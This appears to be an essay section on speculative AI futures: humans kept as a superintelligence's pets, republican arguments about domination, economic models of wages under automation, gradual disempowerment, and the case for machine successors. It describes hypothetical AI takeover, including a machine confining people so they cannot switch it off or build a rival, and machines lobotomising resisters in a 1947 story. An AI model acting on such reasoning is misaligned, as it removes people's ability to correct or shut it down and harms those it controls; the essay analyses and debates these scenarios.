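People are fond of pets for reasons that might not apply to a machine. Humans evolved to care for helpless infants, and a puppy's large eyes and clumsy movements set off some of the same feelings. Dogs have also lived with people for at least 15,000 years. They helped with hunting and guarding, and the tamer ones presumably got more food. Keeping a dog also costs most households little compared with their other expenses.

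A very powerful machine could keep people even more easily than people keep dogs. It would not have evolved any affection for them, though its builders might manage to create something similar. The shared history is harder to judge. People and AI systems have lived together for only a few years, but the systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about kindness and love. They might pick up some concern for people from this, or only learn to write as though they had it.

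People also reshape the animals they love. They have bred wolves into pugs, many of which struggle to breathe because owners liked flat faces, and they routinely neuter pets to prevent unwanted litters. A machine could reshape people much faster by editing their genes. Tyson suggested that computers could breed docile humans and eradicate violent ones, according to a *Daily Mail* report relayed by Siegel (2015) in *Elon Musk claims artificial intelligence will treat humans like 'labradors'*. After a few generations, people might be healthy and contented but have little in common with those who first lost control to machines.

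A machine could alter its pets directly instead of waiting for breeding to take effect. The machines in Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, the 1947 story that Minsky later used as a warning, have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". lukeprog recounts that they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise those who resist. An owner who cares only about its pets' safety and mood has no reason to respect their wish to be left alone.

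In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep humans as pets, even if it liked something human-like. Suppose its training left it with a taste for conversation. It could talk to people, who get tired and repeat themselves, or it could build partners that suited its taste better and used less energy. Humans would survive only if nothing the superintelligence could make satisfied that taste better.

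The argument is weaker if the machine values people themselves and not only what they provide. Most owners would not exchange their old dog for a healthier and more obedient one, because they care about that particular dog. If a machine cared about particular people in the same way, no invention could replace them. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that developers can't yet aim for such a specific goal. They are right that affection for individuals can't be taken for granted, but they have not shown that training on human writing could never produce it.

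### How little concern would be enough?

Even a machine that cared about people only very slightly might let them live, if it cost almost nothing to do so. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, has argued along these lines in online discussions with Soares. The size of the cost is easy to estimate. Earth has a radius of about 6,370 kilometres and orbits the Sun at a distance of about 150 million kilometres, so the share of the Sun's light that falls on it is

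(6,370 / (2 × 150,000,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than half a billionth. A machine that used all the Sun's energy could leave Earth its sunlight and still have more than 99.9999999 per cent of the total. If it was willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people's survival, that would be more than enough.

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky answered the argument that machines would spare humans because doing so would take only a tiny fraction of their resources. He pointed out that the French businessman Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 merely because it was the same tiny fraction of his wealth. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the small fraction is reason enough by itself. But Christiano's argument also relies on machines having some concern for people, however slight, and many rich people do give small parts of their fortunes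 to strangers. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether that concern would be very small or zero.

Leaving the planet to people might also require a machine to give up much more than the calculation suggests. The sacrifice is tiny only if the machine can already use the rest of the solar system. While it is still confined to Earth, people take up land and electricity that it could use for its own purposes. They might also switch it off or build a rival. A machine with very little concern for people would therefore have a reason to keep a small number of them somewhere secure rather than leave them the planet. This may be the most plausible way for people to become something like pets, though "zoo animals" would be more accurate.

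### Would a kind owner be good enough?

Life as a machine's pet could be good, judged by comfort. Hundreds of millions of people go hungry today, and many die of treatable diseases. A benevolent machine could presumably feed and cure them all. Anyone who thinks a good life is simply a long, healthy and pleasant one has little reason to refuse such a life.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that freedom requires more than good treatment. Drawing on the republican tradition in political thought, he argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces him to take account of her interests as she sees them. The dominating person need not actually interfere. A rider may let his horse wander wherever it likes, but the horse still isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins whenever he chooses.

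In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023), a philosopher at Monash University, applies this idea to Minsky's remark. Many people who worry about superintelligence want to make it friendly. Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still dominate people, and that "the pets of kind owners are still pets". He concludes that anyone who believes research might lead to superintelligence has a strong reason to stop that research.

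Sparrow considers whether a machine could avoid dominating people by asking what they want and doing it, like a civil service. He thinks this would not be enough, because a government leaves its citizens free only if they can challenge its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people could only hope that it kept doing what they wanted.

Citizens pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow says people who lived at a machine's mercy would fail it. They would try to guess what the machine wanted and avoid annoying it, much as pets work to please their owners, and would struggle to make plans without worrying about its reaction. He thinks many women and employees already know what this is like.

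Sparrow's case is weakest if the machine's designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone. He says people would still be unfree, because it could harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this pushes republican ideas to their limits. Among humans, a master's power matters even when he is kind, because he may lose his temper, or die and leave his slaves to a cruel son. If a machine's aims could not change, the main practical reason to fear its power would disappear, leaving only the inequality. But Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits, and he points out that fixed aims would also preserve any mistake the designers had made.

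Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replied that Sparrow's argument would also apply to God. Many philosophers conceive of God as perfectly good and far more powerful than any machine, and nobody could overthrow him either. If domination is always bad, people should hope that God does not exist, even if they expect him to treat them well. Luck thinks many people will find this hard to accept and should therefore give up the idea that more freedom is always better.

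Luck supports this with two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence gives people technology that gradually corrupts them, until they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In the first, the machine can't act against people's interests, and they destroy or enslave all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. Luck prefers the second, although the machine dominates people there. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have under a power that would overrule them only when this was right.

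Parents already have a power of this kind. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all of parents' arbitrary power over their children would also damage the care and intimacy that children need. Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

Luck's futures show that a power beyond human control could sometimes prevent a terrible wrong. But the reader knows that the machine in the story is good because Luck says so. People deciding whether to build a real one would have to judge its motives in advance, and if they were wrong, they could not take its power away. Unlike God's existence, the machine's existence is up to them. Luck is not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

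The disagreement affects whether people should take the risk of building such a machine. Luck compares the decision to boarding a plane when the best possible outcome is a hijacking that everyone survives. Suppose life without superintelligence is worth 0, extinction is −100, and life as pets is the best people can hope for if they build the machine. If life as pets is worth −10, as Sparrow's view might suggest, no odds make the risk worthwhile. If it is worth +10, as Wozniak might say, people should take the risk only if the chance of extinction is below about 9 per cent. Both calculations assume that nobody else will build the machine anyway.

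Pettit holds that freedom from domination comes in degrees, so people could be partly free under a superintelligence. People who could choose between several machines of similar power, and move from one to another, would be freer than a dog, which can't change its owner. They would be freer still if the machines could hold each other to agreements about how to treat people. But if the machines cooperated against them, people would have nobody to appeal to.

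## What it would mean to become obsolete

Obsolete people would be of no use to anyone in power, unlike people kept as pets, whose owners would at least want them. People could become obsolete without any machine seizing control.

"Obsolete" can mean three things here. Human labour might no longer be worth what it costs to keep a worker alive. Humans might no longer control companies, governments and other institutions. Or machines might replace humanity altogether, as the beings whose lives make the future worth having. These need not happen together. A pensioner does no paid work but can help vote a government out, while a factory worker in a dictatorship may be essential to the economy but have no say in how the country is run.

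### Full unemployment

In the 1968 Playboy essay that quoted Minsky, Arthur C. Clarke called fears about automation "both well grounded and premature". He accepted that automation had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed, and thought this might remain true for decades. But he expected that long before the late twenty-first century, even superior people would find their talents as hard to sell as their muscle power. He thought handymen, gardeners, construction workers and fishermen would keep their jobs longest, because their work needs dexterity and adaptability more than intelligence, though specially educated apes might eventually take those jobs too. He concluded that societies would have to plan for "full unemployment".

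Clarke imagined a generation that took a basic income for granted from birth, worth $100,000 a year in 1984 money. He also thought the best human population for a world run by machines was probably very low, perhaps a million. If the machines regarded any more than that as an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped that "such drastic measures will not be necessary".

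The joke points to a weakness in the basic income. An employer pays wages because it needs the work, but an income for people nobody needs is a gift, and whoever pays it can decide how many people to support. Clarke was fairly cheerful, though. He pictured a small, well-educated and mostly nomadic humanity living beside the machines' culture much as the Amish live beside modern America, and he thought this could last for centuries.

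In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate, compared workers to horses. He expected human labour to become less important in production, as horses had in farming after tractors arrived. The economic historian Gregory Clark later reported that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

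### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists doubt that machines could leave people with nothing to do. Their reason is comparative advantage, the principle behind Simon's expectation that people would keep some jobs. Leaving a job to people can make economic sense even when machines are better at it, and people will have a comparative advantage in something unless machines are better at everything by exactly the same factor.

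That does not guarantee a living. Suppose an AI-controlled robot can make ten care visits in an hour, while a person can make one. If the robot rents for $2 an hour, ten visits cost $2, and nobody who can rent one will pay a person more than 20 cents for a visit. Someone who makes one visit an hour then earns at most $1.60 in an eight-hour day. In general, the most a person can earn in an hour is

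robot's hourly rent × (person's output per hour ÷ robot's output per hour)

If robots were scarce and rented for $200 an hour, the same visit could pay up to $20. The limit disappears if customers insist on a human carer.

Whether people can live on $1.60 a day depends on prices. The robots would make most other things cheaper too. If goods required only work, an hour's pay would buy the carer at least as much of anything as she could have made herself in an hour, so the robots could not make her poorer. But bread also requires land, and a warm room requires energy. If a field earns more from a data centre than from wheat, the price of bread can rise while her wage falls. Horses faced the same problem, since a farmer with a tractor could find a better use for their pasture.

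In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin use a common comparison between humans and ants to discuss the optimistic view. A superintelligence might find it useful to trade with people, just as people might with ants, because its own time would have other uses. That would give it a reason to employ people, but it wouldn't stop it from taking the land they live on.

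### Two models of wages

How far wages would fall, and when, depends on assumptions that economists have only recently begun to spell out. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises over time. The tasks depend on one another, so extra output in one does little to make up for a shortage in another.

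Let L be the amount of human labour and K the amount of machinery, measured so that one unit of either does the same work. In this model, labour stays scarcer than machinery as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below

K ÷ (K + L)

If machines can do three times as much work as the whole workforce, labour stays scarce until 75 per cent of tasks can be automated. Until then, people do only what machines can't, and they earn more than a machine doing the same amount of work. Once automation passes that limit, too few of those tasks remain to occupy everybody, so some people have to compete with machines and wages fall to what a machine earns. If investors then triple the amount of machinery, the limit rises to 90 per cent and labour may become scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation.

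Long-run wages depend on whether people ever run out of harder tasks. Wages may rise forever if human tasks have no limit on their difficulty and enough very difficult ones remain. If the brain's finite capacity sets a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, and in these scenarios wages collapse while growth is up to ten times as fast as usual. In another scenario, AI quickly automates office work but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough machinery.

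*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises scenarios in which wages grow at first but collapse before machines can do everything. Rising pay would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe. If governments reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages could keep growing even when full automation was possible. Slower automation would also help workers, but the economy would give up a growing share of what it could have produced.

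In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is more hopeful about pay. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can do every kind of useful work, even a therapist's, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality may be supplementary.

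In this model, machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. Comparative advantage can't keep any of it exclusively human, because a fixed number of workers would then hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may stay human because automating it isn't worth the computing power. In both cases a worker earns at most the cost of the computing that could replace her, just as the robot's rent limited the carer's wage. Total pay therefore stops growing while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

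Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. The computers would therefore match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. To match eight billion brains, computing would have to grow between 80,000-fold and eight-million-fold. At 3.3-fold a year, the recent growth rate for AI chips, that would take roughly nine to thirteen years. Labour's share of income could then fall from at most a half to at most 1 per cent in about four more years. Few people would expect growth that fast to last that long, and the comparison assumes that software uses computing as efficiently as a brain does.

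Average wages nevertheless end up higher in this model than in a world without AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI and produce exactly what they would have produced before. If they would earn more there than outside, the economy could increase its output by creating such zones, and competitive markets would already have done so. But the proof covers only average wages, and some skills could lose most of their value. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that a zone without AI would have to compete with everybody else for land and energy, though he thinks AI would also help increase the supply of both.

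In their reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the gains to workers "much less assured". The proof compares full automation with none, whereas real workers would start from today's partial automation. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change how the economy divides its income. But the three economists expect the transition to be slow. The performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors grew by 48 per cent a year around 2000, but by only 8 per cent a year around 2010. They also cite a study which found that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

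The early employment figures are mixed. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford reported that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Both findings could be right, since employers can hire fewer beginners without changing the pay of the staff they already have. Neither is much evidence about the effects of full automation, because the largest losses come late in the models, as they did in the history of horses.

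Even if wages didn't fall, people would matter less to the economy. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

### Institutions that no longer need people

That indifference could spread from the economy to politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without the sudden takeover that most writers on AI risk have in mind. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote, choose what to buy, and protest, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that runs without human work.

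In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by doing work that companies need. If AI does that work, less money reaches households, and companies have less reason to care what households want. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that does not. Students and employers will also invest less in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes it even harder for people to compete with machines.

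States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. If a government spends $10 billion on schools and the pupils later earn enough to pay an extra $15 billion in tax, even a ruler who cares nothing for children would build the schools. But if wages fall to a tenth of their old level, the same schools bring in $1.5 billion, and only kindness or the fear of losing an election would keep them open. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, whose governments are funded by oil or similar income, so they need their people's taxes less and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

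Even a dictator has to avoid angering too many soldiers and police officers. Automated forces would remove this check, just as Mumford thought automation had freed large technical systems from depending on people who might disobey. Better surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began, so people might also lose the option to revolt.

The argument about culture is that, in the past, beliefs that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, a belief could spread even if it harmed everyone who held it.

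Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another would only shift the problem from one to the other. Governments now depend on citizens for money. If the state instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government at a time when it needed them less than ever.

In this account, people could steadily lose influence even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked, because competition would push owners to ask for things that had this effect. The mildest result is *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but no longer determine what the economy produces or what governments do. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can't even secure food, land or basic freedoms, even though the world as a whole is wealthy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

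### Would people let it happen?

The most obvious objection is that people would vote against becoming obsolete. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the legal status of AI agents, predicts that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, and suggests redistributing the gains through tax credits or a universal basic income. Norway's history partly supports this view. The country has earned enormous oil revenue since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. But Norway's government has always needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, so its experience can't show what would happen if a state no longer needed people for this work.

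People could also own the machines. Someone who lives on dividends does not need a job, and pension funds already give millions of workers a stake in large companies. However, many people own almost nothing, and property rights depend on the state's willingness to protect them. If ownership did protect its holders, the most likely result would be a small class of powerful owners and a large number of people they did not need. This seems a more likely danger than even the richest shareholders losing their influence.

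Another hope is that AI systems would warn people. If they were honest and served their users well, they could explain where each policy was leading and help those who stood to lose to organise. Competition would still be a problem even if everyone were well informed, because a company that knows automation weakens workers everywhere may still profit from automating first.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, much as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by rushing to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause mass movements, new laws or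 violent conflict long before machines could do everything. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could divert or reverse the process.

Jedlička is right that a slow decline gives people time to resist. This makes a smooth decline unlikely, although a violent conflict might leave people no better off. A general strike, however, loses much of its power once the economy no longer needs workers, so people who wait until the losses are obvious may have little left to bargain with. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous machines. During that stage some workers would profit from the change, which could make united opposition harder to organise.

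People have always delegated decisions to officials, doctors and experts, and doing so is not dangerous in itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), delegation threatens humanity's future only when people permanently lose the means to change the objectives, rules and authority they have handed over. A city that lets software run its traffic lights keeps control if it can cancel the contract and somebody else can run the lights. If nobody else can, the council may still meet and pass resolutions, but it can't change how the lights are run.

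### Machines as successors

Some people would not see the end of human importance as a tragedy if something better took over. Ross Quillian came close to this view when he told Darrach that in a conflict his loyalties would go to intelligent life, "no matter in what medium it may arise".

There is a serious moral argument for welcoming machines that surpass humans. Most people now reject the idea that someone's skin colour or sex determines how much their life matters. If a machine could think, love and suffer as people do, it would be hard to explain why its life should matter less because it was made of silicon. A future full of such machines could contain far more knowledge, art and happiness than human beings could ever produce. Anyone who values those things, no matter who enjoys them, has a reason to welcome that future.

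The roboticist Hans Moravec developed this view in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He regarded intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, an idea Minsky later took up, and expected people to benefit from the machines' work for a time and then "silently fade away" like aged parents. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Moravec also argued for hurrying because every civilisation will eventually face a threat such as a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expanding Sun. A larger and more capable culture can survive larger disasters, which are rarer, so one that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving forever".

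The mathematics is sound. A civilisation with a 10 per cent risk of destruction each century has a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting 50 centuries. But if growth halves the risk each century, from 10 per cent to 5, 2.5 and so on, the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent.

But this argument is about how long a culture lasts, and the people in it could still disappear. It is also a weak reason to hurry. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, so waiting another century to make the machines safer would add about a one-in-a-million risk of such a strike. A natural pandemic is more likely, but machines could help people fight one without replacing them.

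Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, has defended succession more recently. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that it is inevitable because no single authority can make humanity act as one, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said the successors could include people who had enhanced themselves with AI. He thought humanity could be proud of producing designed minds, which he saw as a major new stage in the history of the universe.

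The last of Sutton's four claims is the least certain, since greater intelligence does not always bring power and people may be able to choose what their machines want. Even if all four were true, they would show only that succession will happen. Few people think the inevitability of death is a reason to hasten it. To justify his pride, Sutton needs a separate argument that the successors' lives would be good.

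In a 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, Good imagined that machines had taken over and people had died out. The machines' society would continue in a complex and interesting way, but it would apparently be pointless, because "there would be no one there to be interested". If machines can't be conscious, only a "zombie world" would remain, in which everything happened as if someone were conscious.

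Good gave this world a utility of zero. He thought that was still better than the negative utility of many past societies, in which a few people lived in luxury and most in misery. But it is far worse than a future in which people live well. His objection also exposes a gap in Quillian's principle of loyalty to intelligence, since a machine might be highly intelligent and feel nothing.

There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines. AI systems trained on human writing could describe feelings convincingly whether or not they had any. People would therefore have to judge whether it would be good for machines to succeed humans without knowing whether those machines were conscious.

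Suppose that a good human future is worth 1 and a civilisation of happy machines is worth 10, because it would be larger and last longer. If conscious machines are sure to be happy, succession has the higher expected value as long as the chance that machines are conscious is above 10 per cent. But conscious machines could be miserable, perhaps because their designers never checked. If misery is as likely as happiness and equally intense, succession is worth zero on average, the same as Good's zombie world.
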